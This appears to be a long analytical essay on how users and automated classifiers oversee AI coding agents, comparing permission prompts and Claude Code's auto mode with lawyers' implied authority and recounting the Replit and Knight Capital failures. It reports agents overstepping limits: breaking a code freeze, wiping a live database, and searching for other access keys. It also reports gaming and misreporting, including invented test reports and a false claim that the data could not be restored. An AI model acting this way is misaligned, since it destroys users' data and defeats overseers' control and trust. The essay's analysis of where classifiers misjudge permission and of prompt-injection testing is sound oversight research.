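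In the study, 80 volunteers each received 12 such requests, half of them unsafe, with prompts that showed different amounts of information. Participants approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests when the prompt gave an ordinary short description. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43 per cent, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 33 per cent. Approvals were lowest, at 24 per cent, when the prompt combined the same facts into a statement of what the action would do, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The drop from 33 to 24 per cent is small enough to be due to chance, but the overall drop from 55 per cent is large.

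Results from the browser game give some support for putting the consequence into the question itself. The command that players missed most often ran a script with a harmless name, and 65 per cent of players approved it. The log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside address, but players were apparently not looking there.

Better prompts take longer to read. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the best one. With the best prompt, participants approved slightly fewer of the harmless requests and still let through about a quarter of the unsafe ones. Half the requests in the test were unsafe. Participants would probably do worse on a real project, where almost no requests are unsafe. An agent that made all 200 of its daily prompts this informative would double the reading and might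 well drive the user to turn them off.

The two remedies therefore depend on each other, because users have time for informative questions only if there are few of them, and asking fewer questions helps little if they aren't informative. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 48 people confirmed an agent's work either at points along the way or only at the end. They finished their tasks about 14 per cent faster with the intermediate checks, and 81 per cent preferred them. These headline results suggest that users will accept a few well-placed interruptions, but they don't show that the checks would catch a dangerous action.

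An agent on the shared drive could show the manager its plan before starting, so that she can tell it the old leases matter. It could then work without asking until it was about to delete something permanently. At that point it would ask for her approval, telling her how many files it would delete and whether another copy exists, and repeating her instruction about the leases. Ten questions like this would take her less than six minutes at 33 seconds each, while 200 ordinary prompts at 16 seconds each would take almost an hour. Many users would probably welcome such questions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent of developers wanted their agents to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted this when instructions were ambiguous. But something has to pick the ten actions out of the 200 before the manager has seen any of them.

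## A classifier that answers in the user's place

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, is meant to pick out dangerous actions. It decides most of them itself, without a question to the user, and the agent carries on.

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the mode as a "middle path" between frequent approvals and no checks. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, current versions of Claude Code normally start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan.

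### How the classifier decides

Rules written by a user or her employer still apply in auto mode, and low-risk actions such as reading a file go ahead without review. For most other actions, the classifier judges whether the action could do serious harm, such as permanently destroying data or changing systems that other people rely on, and whether the user authorised it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision.

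The classifier treats anything the agent does on its own initiative as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent hit a login error and began searching for other access keys without asking, which the classifier is meant to block. Crane's agent did something similar at PocketOS, although he was using Cursor.

The user can also forbid actions in conversation. If she tells Claude not to publish her code until she has reviewed it, the classifier should block any attempt until she lifts the ban, even if Claude decides that she would be satisfied. But the classifier rereads the ban from the conversation at each check, so compaction can erase it, as it may have erased Summer Yue's. Anthropic recommends a written rule for any restriction that must stay in force.

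When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. She gets a notification and can approve the action herself. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary permission prompts return.

That threshold counts blocks regardless of what was at stake in each. Three blocked attempts to install a minor program will cause the system to consult the user again, but the user won't be asked about a single doubtful deletion that the classifier allows. A lawyer, by contrast, decides whether to call her client based on how much the decision matters.

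### Seeing the danger but misreading the permission

In March, Anthropic published the classifier's error rates. On 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work with Claude Code, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent, or about 40. Anthropic also collected 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. Employees had refused these actions, or someone had flagged them afterwards. Auto mode missed 17 per cent of them, or about nine. Because there were only 52 cases, the true rate could easily be as low as 9 per cent or as high as 30. Anthropic has since given the classifier a newer model and more rules, so today's rates may be different.

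The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick check that leans towards blocking. On its own, it would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions and missed three or four of the 52 dangerous ones. The second stage rechecks whatever the first has flagged, which removes some 810 false alarms but lets through five or six more of the dangerous actions. That may well be a good tradeoff, but Anthropic chose it for every user, whereas a lawyer can ask each client how much he minds being disturbed.

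In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. In one case, the user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the dangerous action was a force-push, which overwrites the shared record of changes and can erase a colleague's work. Her request would cover fixing typos or removing leftover test code, but she had said nothing about overwriting the record. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as permission for the later action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

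AI reviewers can do much better when the permission is written down. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reviewing systems on the same operations with different evidence about who had allowed them. For example, an employee with delegated power to make a refund may properly do so until a manager withdraws that power. Two systems judged all 160 test cases correctly. The other six made mistakes, and one allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden operations.

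*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed 81 per cent of overreaching actions on deliberately ambiguous requests. These requests were a much harder workload than Anthropic's ordinary traffic.

Vague requests also make the agent itself more likely to overstep. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with its permission checks off. When the request spelled out what the user consented to, Claude Code never overstepped. When they removed only that passage, it overstepped in 17.1 per cent of the scenarios. In one, the user casually asked it to tidy a folder of five files, and it deleted all five, including the only copy of the passwords for a live system. The classifier meant to catch such mistakes is also weakest on vague requests.

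Adding a second classifier doesn't necessarily help. When Jing and colleagues added one after their best classifier, it corrected the only wrong approval in 1,215 requests but also rejected 171 valid requests.

### Are users safer?

Auto mode can make mistakes and still protect people better than prompts they have stopped reading. Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Auto mode did better at every severity level Anthropic tested. The model that graded the harm also scored how explicitly the user had requested each action.

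This comparison calls for caution because users chose their own modes. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it flags sessions in each mode. Suppose its safety systems flag one manual session in 100 but three auto-mode sessions in 100, because auto-mode sessions run longer. Serious harm would then be slightly more common in auto mode, at 7.2 of every 10,000 sessions, than in manual mode, at 6.3.

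The scoring also has a weakness, because a model had to decide whether the user had asked for the harmful action, and the classifier gets that judgement wrong most often. If the scoring model also took "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, it would treat the damage as requested and not count it. Such cases probably make up a larger share of the harm that remains in auto mode, since the classifier has already stopped many of the more obvious ones.

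The test with planted commands avoids both problems, because every tester faced a command that nobody had requested. The classifier blocked about six times as many of those commands as the testers refused. Together, the two results make it likely that most users are safer in auto mode, though the exact size of the gap is unreliable.

Developers can also improve a classifier for everyone at once, which they can't do with tired users. Apollo Research, a safety company working with Anthropic, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples. After Anthropic made changes in response, the classifier missed 7 per cent of attacks, down from 12 per cent.

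When auto mode came out, Willison (2026) raised different doubts in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. He worried mainly about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file it will read. He was unconvinced by defences that rely on AI, because a model may not give the same answer every time. He wanted agents to run by default in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and network connections they can use, whatever any model decides.

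By August Willison agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to approve everything, but he wanted more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, had made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with no safeguards on, only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The models themselves were resisting nearly every attack, so the test provides little evidence of what the classifier adds. Willison still prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. That would also help with the nine missed actions, since an agent couldn't overwrite the shared record without access to it.

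### Implied authority, judged in advance

The lawyer's nearest equivalent to auto mode is implied authority under Rule 1.2(a). *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that, under agency law, an agent has authority for an act only if she reasonably believes the principal's instructions cover it. Kolt notes that instructions are nearly always open to interpretation, so the agent has to infer the principal's wishes from his words, his conduct and the situation. The classifier has to answer much the same question when it decides whether the user's instructions cover a force-push.

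If a lawyer gets this wrong, her client or a court judges her afterwards, whereas in auto mode a classifier judges the agent before it acts. Judging beforehand is better when the damage would be permanent, because a court can award money for lost records but can't bring them back.

A court can hear the client explain what he meant, but the classifier has only what the user typed. The client can also challenge his lawyer's step when he learns about it. When the classifier wrongly allows an action, the user gets no message that a decision was made, so she may find out only when a colleague asks about missing work. When it blocks an action, the reason it returns in most sessions is just the name of a rule. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and found sizeable gaps in transparency and user control.

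A bigger difference is that nobody consults the user about an action once auto mode's classifier has decided that the user authorised it. A lawyer with implied authority to take a step still has to consult her client reasonably about means and keep him informed. Anthropic also designed auto mode to nudge Claude to keep working instead of stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions depend on them. As a result, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026).

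Even a classifier that never misread a permission would leave this gap. In the example of the slow sales report, suppose a sales manager had the authority to delete the old orders and told Claude outright to do so, but didn't know about the tax audit. Because she named the action and its target, the classifier should allow it. A lawyer would first have asked whether anyone else used the records, and that question would have saved the orders.

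### Predicted consent and actual consent

Users arguably lose very little when a classifier answers for them. If a user clicks yes without reading, her click gives the agent no information about what she wants, so she loses only the click when a good prediction replaces it. She is better protected from harm, and she can give the attention this frees up to plans, which users do read.

Yan's experiment gives this view some support. A third group of participants had a model that allowed eight of the 18 actions itself and referred the other ten to them, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. Yet these participants blocked only 54 per cent of the seven, compared with 60 per cent in the group that answered every prompt. The difference is too small to show that the model's help made people's judgement worse, but the help clearly didn't make it reliable. If the model had blocked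 the seven actions itself, none would have happened.

But half of that group approved the $12 travel insurance. Yan counts each approval as a failure because the task didn't call for insurance. Some participants no doubt clicked without thinking, but others may have read the prompt and decided they wanted the insurance. A model that refused for them would have scored better on protection by overruling a decision that was theirs to make.

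The opposing view is that a prediction of consent is not consent, however accurate it is. A lawyer who is 97 per cent sure that her client would take a settlement offer still can't accept it for him, and it is no defence that he turns out to be pleased. Comment 2 lets her act without a new conversation only if he has already told her what he wants. Mogill did argue that lawyers could file for the release of jailed clients partly because the clients would very probably have agreed. But he allowed this because the lawyers couldn't reach them in time, whereas a Claude Code user may be sitting in front of the screen.

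A user who read about the classifier and switched on auto mode can reasonably be said to have consented to the mode itself. The case for consent is weaker when the user got auto mode by default. The first time this happens in a terminal, Anthropic shows a notice at the top of the session with a link to the documentation. The user can change the mode at any time, but a user who ignores the notice has given only silence, which lawyers can't normally treat as informed consent. Users who had already chosen another mode keep it unless they accept an offer to switch.

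The case for the classifier is stronger for routine actions. Most people have no view on whether the agent should install a standard package, and asking them 50 times a day makes them more likely to miss the one important question. The case fails when a user would want to make the decision herself even if someone could predict her answer, or when the decision depends on facts she has never told the agent. In those situations the classifier may reduce the harm she suffers, but it also takes away her say in the decision.

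### Which decisions users keep

Some of auto mode's most enthusiastic users have set similar limits for themselves. Vorwerck interviewed engineers for Anthropic's own blog, so they were not a random sample. Kai Zhou of Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all his coding but switches it off when Claude reviews a colleague's work, so that he can read each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health set his auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman of Gusto, a business software company, said that "you're still responsible for what happens", and he checks each step by hand when a session involves live systems.

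These engineers have in effect written their own short version of Rule 1.2(a)'s list of reserved decisions. Anthropic likewise still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". In March it conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

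Anthropic found that testers approved most dangerous commands, so this advice makes sense only if the user's review differs from theirs, with few enough actions that she reads each one. The advice also depends on her noticing that the work has become high-stakes. Crane thought his agent was fixing a login problem in a test system, so he would have had no reason to switch modes.

The classifier could help with this, because it usually detects the danger even when it misjudges the permission. Whenever an action looks dangerous and the user's agreement is only inferred, it could ask her, "You asked me to clean up the pull request. May I overwrite the shared record?" rather than judge both the danger and the permission itself. Anthropic's system already does part of this. The user can approve a blocked action from a list of recent blocks. Approval given in conversation must name the action and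 what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, and it normally covers only that one action.

Asking in every such case would have exposed most of the nine misses. The first stage gives a rough upper limit on the number of questions, since it flags 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions. For an agent that takes 300 actions a day, that would be about 25 questions, which would take a manager about 75 minutes at three minutes each. The real number should be lower, because many of the flagged actions are not dangerous and she wouldn't need to answer again where she had already given explicit permission.

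## Technical choices the principal cannot judge

A manager with time for 25 questions a day still has to understand them. If she has never written software and an agent asks whether it may force-push to a branch, her approval means little even if she considers the question carefully. Lawyers have the same difficulty with their clients, and American courts have mostly dealt with it by letting the lawyer decide.

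### The question nobody put to Homero Gonzalez

Homero Gonzalez faced five felony drug charges in a federal court in Texas. Before jury selection, a magistrate judge called the lawyers to the bench and asked whether the parties agreed to let her run it. Magistrate judges are junior federal judges appointed to eight-year terms by district judges, who serve for life. Gonzalez's lawyer agreed. The magistrate judge then asked whether Gonzalez was present and whether he needed an interpreter, and the lawyer answered yes to both. Nobody asked Gonzalez whether he agreed. According to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Backs Lawyer's Decision on Magistrate Jury Selection*, he had no interpreter with him when his lawyer agreed. A district judge presided over the trial, and the jury convicted Gonzalez on every count.

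Gonzalez appealed, arguing that the choice was his to make. In *Gonzalez v. United States* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him 8-1. The Court assumed that he had not heard or not understood the exchange at the bench, and still held that his lawyer's consent was enough.

Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, reasoned that a lawyer's choices at trial depend on the rules of evidence and procedure, immediate tactics and the overall trial strategy. These "can be difficult to explain to a layperson". A magistrate judge might ask jurors different questions than a district judge would, or use a less formal tone, and the lawyer may know which judge would better suit her approach. Explaining this could take a long time, and the client might still not understand. Kennedy added that the lawyer will usually understand procedural choices better than the client, "or at least the law should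 so assume".

This is only partly convincing. Gonzalez could not have known how this magistrate judge handled jurors, but the choice is easy to describe: a judge with a fixed term will run jury selection unless he asks for one appointed for life. Congress apparently thought defendants could understand a similar choice. Justice Thomas, dissenting, pointed out that before a magistrate judge tries a misdemeanour, federal law requires her to explain carefully that the defendant may have a district judge instead, and to get his express consent. A person facing a minor charge therefore hears an explanation that the majority thought too burdensome for Gonzalez. Kennedy replied that running a whole trial is different from selecting a jury, and that Congress had worded the two provisions differently.

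Thomas thought the statute gave magistrate judges no power to select felony juries, no matter who consented. He also saw no reason to treat the right to an independent judge as less fundamental than the right to a jury, which only the defendant can give up.

Justice Scalia accepted the result but not the majority's test, which left tactical decisions to the lawyer and fundamental ones to the client. He wrote that any decision can be tactical, even a guilty plea, because the defendant has to weigh the prosecutor's offer against his chances at trial. He also found no objective way to rank rights. The Constitution guarantees the right to confront witnesses, yet he doubted that many people thought only the defendant could waive it. He would have read the Constitution to let lawyers waive every waivable right except the right to a lawyer, and left any further limits to statutes and court rules.

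Israel (1985), in *Counsel's Control over Defense Strategy*, had found the same problem two decades earlier. The client decides whether to testify and the lawyer decides whether to call any other witness, although both decisions often depend on the same considerations. Israel thought courts were really balancing several factors, including whether the client may want something besides winning. A defendant may want to tell his story in public even if the prosecutor will then bring up his earlier convictions, and his lawyer can't know from legal training how much this matters to him.

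That factor gives an AI agent a better test than whether a choice is technical. The agent should ask the user when something she knows or wants could change the answer. She will rarely care how the agent compresses old files, as long as the method works. Moving the files to a cheaper storage company abroad is just as technical, but the agent should ask first because she may have promised her customers that their data would stay in the country.

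### What made it reasonable to trust the lawyer

Courts can defer to lawyers because other people can judge what the client cannot. The client's ignorance alone is not enough to support Kennedy's argument. Most people can't judge legal advice from a stranger on the internet either, and nobody thinks the stranger should therefore decide for them.

Lawyers share a common training, so a client can assume minimum competence even if he knows nothing about his own lawyer. Kennedy relied on the expertise that members of the bar "should bring to the trial process". In court, a prosecutor will object if the defence lawyer misstates a rule, but has little reason to point out a mistake that helps the prosecution. The judge can also correct errors. The majority was reassured that a district judge was "waiting in the wings" and could have ruled on any objection to the jury selection. Other lawyers can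 read the record later. The transcript of a brief exchange at the bench was enough for them to argue about Gonzalez's consent all the way to the Supreme Court.

None of these checks is fully reliable. The judges and prosecutors in Mount Vernon worked with the overloaded defenders for years and saw nothing wrong. Thomas doubted that a district judge could properly review a jury selection she had not attended, and quoted the Court's earlier remark that "no transcript can recapture the atmosphere". But none of these checks requires the client to understand anything.

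An agent that writes software for someone who can't program usually works without the outside checks that a lawyer faces. No opponent reads its commands, and the user may not know anyone who could. Developers compare models on shared tests, but a high average score doesn't show whether the agent has understood a particular user's database. The agent's log may contain every command it ran, but the log is useful only if someone can understand it.

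### The database that supposedly could not be restored

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried building an app on Replit. Replit's users describe what they want in ordinary language, and an AI agent writes the software. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the company promoted the service with the story of a manager who had "0 coding skills". Lemkin was delighted at first. After three and a half days he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his subscription, and he wrote that he wasn't even mad about it.

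He soon found the agent inventing data and test reports that hid its bugs. He declared a freeze, forbidding it to change anything without his permission. heise's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* adds that the project's instruction file required the agent to show him every proposed change first. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

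When Lemkin asked about this, the agent confirmed that it had deleted the data without permission. It also told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not recover the data because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. But Lemkin did recover his data with a rollback. On 20 July he tried to impose another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds of his first request that day.

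Most of this account comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, but Fortune (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirming that the agent had deleted production data, which he called "unacceptable". The reports differ on details. The Stack reproduces a post dated 18 July about the deletion, while Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* places the discovery on the ninth day of the trial, which would be 19 July by The Register's dates. Lemkin said he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The Register puts this remark next to the invented data, whereas SaaStr connects the warnings with the freeze. None of the reports contradicts the order of events, in which the freeze came first, followed by the deletion, the false report and the recovery.

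Lemkin could not have judged what the command would do. SaaStr admits that it never imagined the test and live versions of the app would share one database. If the agent had shown him the command and waited, he could not have told from it that his customers' data was at risk. He could still have refused, because anyone can apply the instruction "no changes" without knowing what a change does, but the agent never asked him.

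Lemkin was no better able to judge the agent's account of the damage. The account was specific and confident, and people tend to believe an admission that makes the speaker look bad. He told Fortune that he would have challenged it if he had known what he later learned.

Lemkin called the false claim a lie. SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion, but also reports that it had no access to Replit's documentation on rollbacks, so the claim may have been a guess presented as fact. Either way, a user who believed it might have given up on data that was still there. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide clearly stated that a rollback covered database changes. Lemkin could have checked this in a few minutes without any programming skill if he had had a reason to doubt the agent.

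According to Replit's *Development and production*, Replit has since separated the two databases, so the agent's sessions use test data. Recovery has also changed. Under Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, a rollback leaves the database alone unless the user selects an extra option, and restoring the live database is a separate procedure. If an agent told a user today that an ordinary rollback won't bring back her live data, it would be right, but she could still recover the data through the separate procedure. Whether an action can be undone is itself a technical question, and an answer from last year may now be wrong.

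### Experts take shortcuts too

SaaStr was working without a developer, who might have asked at the start which database the agent was using. Putting an expert in charge should help, but interviews with experts suggest they also leave a lot to the agent.

Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Thirteen had been programming for at least seven years. Several checked an agent's plan instead of its code, assuming the plan accurately described what the agent had done. "I just look at the plan," said one, who did not care what the agent did in between. Another had developed a routine of writing specifications that a model could "blindly follow".

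Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, so people evidently read plans. But they can't tell from a plan whether the agent followed it. Lemkin's agent broke a code freeze, which is a much simpler instruction than a plan.

Outside their own specialities, the developers were in a position closer to Lemkin's. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another said they usually had to trust the model when working with an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code). Years of experience in another language probably help a developer spot clumsy Go code, but not a mistake that only a Go programmer would recognise.

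Some of the 17 were much stricter, and one read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that person to know exactly how the code worked. The researchers regard the shortcuts as necessary because nobody can follow everything an agent does. Their study did not measure how often a plan misled anyone, and the agents of mid-2025 were far less capable than today's. However, the concern persists with newer agents. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of their own code.

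Mitchell and colleagues build their main argument on the second of these worries. They claim that using agents erodes the skills needed to supervise them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They take the idea from Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when it fails and she has to step in. A programmer whose agent writes all the database code will get worse at noticing a dangerous command, and a beginner may never learn to notice one. One of Dhanorkar's interviewees had already struggled with a change as small as a font size because they had not written the code.

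This is less of a problem in legal representation, because the client has no legal skill to lose and the lawyer keeps hers by doing the work. A programmer who delegates to an agent is both the principal and the expert, so the person who stops practising is the one who has to catch the agent's mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They answer that people evaluate the results of a search engine, but have to authorise an agent's actions while a long plan is running. That explains why supervising agents is harder, but it doesn't show that supervisors' skills will keep declining. Their paper is a review and an argument, with no new experiment. Some of its most striking evidence comes from other activities, such as early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.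 Passi worked on both papers, so they are less independent than they look.

The prediction is most plausible for people who only approve work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that supervisors regularly do the underlying work without AI help, as a surgeon who mostly teaches might keep operating. A company that does this will lose some of the speed it bought the agents for, and may learn whether the practice was worthwhile only when an agent makes a serious mistake.

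### Asking about the result

If the principal can't judge a technique, an agent can ask about its consequences instead. Take the command that wiped Lemkin's database, which heise gives as "npm run db:push". Commands with this name usually change a database's structure to match the project's code, and they can erase data in the process. An ordinary permission prompt would have shown those words and asked whether to proceed. A question about consequences could have read:

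"This will change the live database that your app's users rely on. It may permanently erase 1,206 executive records and 1,196 company records, and I have not found a backup. You told me to change nothing during the freeze. Should I go ahead, or leave everything as it is?"

Lemkin could have answered this question without knowing any programming. It contains roughly what a lawyer must explain to get informed consent. There is also some evidence that such wording works, since volunteers in the invoice experiment approved far fewer unsafe requests when the prompt stated what the action would do.

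Writing the question this way also helps the agent decide whether to ask it. If the agent can't name any result the user might care about, as with most choices between two ways of compressing a file, it can usually go ahead without asking. But people sometimes care about more than results. Nobody could have told Gonzalez whether the magistrate judge would choose a jury more likely to convict him, but he might still have preferred a judge who didn't need to be reappointed.

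The larger difficulty is that the agent has to foresee a consequence before it can ask about it. SaaStr reports that the agent acted after its database queries came back empty, and heise quotes its output that "the database appears empty". If the agent believed this, it could honestly have asked, "Your database is empty. May I set up its tables? No records will be affected." Lemkin might well have said yes, even during a freeze, and lost his data. The plain-language question would have hidden the agent's mistake from him and from any programmer watching who might have questioned the command. The prompt should therefore also show the exact command, for anyone who can read it.

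The agent also has to report the consequence truthfully. It told Lemkin in ordinary words that the data was gone for good, and he understood the message, but it was wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed their failures or gave inaccurate reasons for their actions. They also report that people tend to take fluent writing as a sign of accuracy, so a clearer prompt may make a false statement more persuasive.

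They describe how training could make this worse. Suppose a developer trains an agent on its users' answers and counts every approval as a success. A mild description of a deletion will get more approvals than an alarming one, so the training will favour mild descriptions, whether or not they are accurate. This is a prediction, and they don't show that it has happened in any product. It would be a strong reason not to train an agent on approvals unless someone checks whether the approved actions were right.

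However, part of the question could come from ordinary software instead of the model. Replit's own systems can establish which database a command will reach, how many records it contains and when Replit last backed it up, and software could add these facts to the prompt. Many database tools can also list a command's changes before making them. If the prompt had shown more than 2,400 records in the live database, Lemkin would have seen that it wasn't empty, whatever the agent had concluded.

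A program can report that a command will change 40 rows in a price table, but not that customers will get wrong invoices on Monday as a result. The agent has to work that out from what it knows about the business, and it may fail to. The user has no independent figure to compare with its answer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking agents' summaries against the raw logs of their actions. This would expose an agent that regularly misdescribes what it does, but usually only after it has acted.

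### Getting a second opinion

A client who doubts his lawyer can consult another, who can read the same papers, has the same training and gains nothing by defending the first lawyer's advice. Some developers do something similar with agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who draw up a plan with several agents and use the agents' disagreements to find gaps or weak assumptions. One of Dhanorkar's interviewees sends the same prompt to two different agents and feels more confident when both give similar answers.

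Disagreement is more useful than agreement to someone who can't judge the answers. If one agent had told Lemkin his data was gone and another had told him to try a rollback, he would have known that at least one was wrong and that he should not give up yet.

Agreement is weaker evidence, because two agents can make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose each agent is wrong about recovery in ten cases out of 100. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in about one case. But if five of each agent's ten errors occur because neither has Replit's documentation, both will be wrong in at least those five, and the user will be more confident in the wrong answer each time. A second agent without the documentation could easily have repeated the first one's false claim to Lemkin.

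Lemkin needed a source with different information, such as the quick-start guide or Replit's support staff. Sometimes a test is better than any opinion. Lemkin learned that the rollback worked when the data came back. The equivalent test before a risky command is to run it on a copy of the database and see what disappears. A layperson can check this by looking for a few familiar records.

For consequential actions, Mitchell and colleagues suggest review by an additional person, and they recommend that whoever oversees the agent should not benefit from approving its output. An hour with a database specialist would probably have cost Lemkin less than the $607.70 he had spent on extra charges in his first few days. That is a sensible price for checking a planned change to a live database, but nobody could pay it for each of 300 actions a day. Most actions would therefore get a second opinion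 only from another model, such as auto mode's classifier, which would still need a way to find out that the database was full.

A second opinion also can't determine what the principal wants. A specialist might have told Lemkin that a rollback would restore the executives' records but discard everything he had added since the last saved state, and only Lemkin could decide whether that loss was acceptable.

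If Mitchell and colleagues are right about fading skills, independent human opinions will become harder to find. A lawyer who reviews another lawyer's advice has usually kept practising law, but a programmer who has spent five years approving an agent's work may just ask the model that produced the work. Companies that want an independent second opinion would have to keep some people who still write and repair database code themselves.

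## Limits set in advance instead of consent each time

A company cannot afford to have a database specialist check each of an agent's 300 actions a day, but it could pay her for one afternoon to help decide what the agent may do without asking. The agent would then have standing authority, permission given in advance for a class of actions, usually within stated limits. Lawyers and stockbrokers have long relied on standing authority when there are too many decisions to discuss one at a time.

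### Occasional reports and discretionary accounts

The comments to Rule 1.4 allow lawyers to report only occasionally on routine matters, which can save a lot of time. Suppose a lawyer collects 600 unpaid invoices a month for a wholesaler. Discussing each one for five minutes would take 50 hours. The wholesaler could instead tell her to accept any plan that repays the debt in full within a year, and she could send him a list at the end of the month.

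The comment lets her report less often, but her authority to accept the payment plans comes from the wholesaler's instruction. Handling 600 invoices doesn't make an unusual step routine. Under the Kansas Judicial Branch's version, a lawyer in litigation should ordinarily consult the client about tactics that might injure or coerce others, so she should call the wholesaler before she asks a court to freeze a small shop's bank account.

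A stockbroker's discretionary account goes further, because the customer gives up consent to each trade. *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, a rule from the American brokerage regulator FINRA, sets the conditions. The customer must authorise a named person in writing, and the firm must accept the account in writing. The broker can then choose what to buy and sell without calling the customer. The firm must promptly approve each order in writing and regularly check for trading that is "excessive in size or frequency" for that customer. Frequency matters because a broker who earns a commission on every trade can drain an account through hundreds of trades that each look sensible.

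A customer who orders 100 shares of a particular company can let the broker choose the price and timing without giving written authority, but this smaller permission normally expires at the end of that business day.

A supervisor might manage to approve 40 orders a day in writing, but can't approve each one when a broker's computers send more than 1,000 a second.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

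On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, made a mistake that cost it more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, found in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) that the trouble began when a technician updated seven servers and missed the eighth. The order was part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

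The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for small investors' orders that day, so Knight had updated its router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted how many shares of an order had traded, and had not retested Power Peg. If Power Peg was switched on, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

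When the market opened at 9.30 a.m., the seven updated servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. The router generated millions of new orders from 212 customer orders. About 4 million trades went through in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake.

Knight had received a warning. From about 8.01 a.m., one of its own systems sent 97 emails to a group of employees, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, employees generally didn't read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them before the market opened.

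Senior staff noticed at the opening that unwanted positions were piling up. But they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those too.

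### Why a $2 million limit did nothing

The SEC already had a rule against this, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to the market. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to have controls that reject an order before it enters the market if it would put the customer or the firm over a total credit or capital limit set in advance. The controls must also reject duplicate-looking orders and orders whose price or size suggests an error, "on an order-by-order basis or over a short period of time". The broker must keep the financial controls under its exclusive control.

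Knight's account that collected the unwanted trades had a limit of $2 million. If the positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed it within the first second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. The screen that employees watched showed positions after the trades had happened, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also didn't display the limits, so employees had to know them.

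Knight also had a check on the prices of individual orders. It didn't apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened, and it would not have caught an endless series of orders at normal prices anyway. The firm knew how to build a better control, because some strategies in one of its trading groups shut down automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

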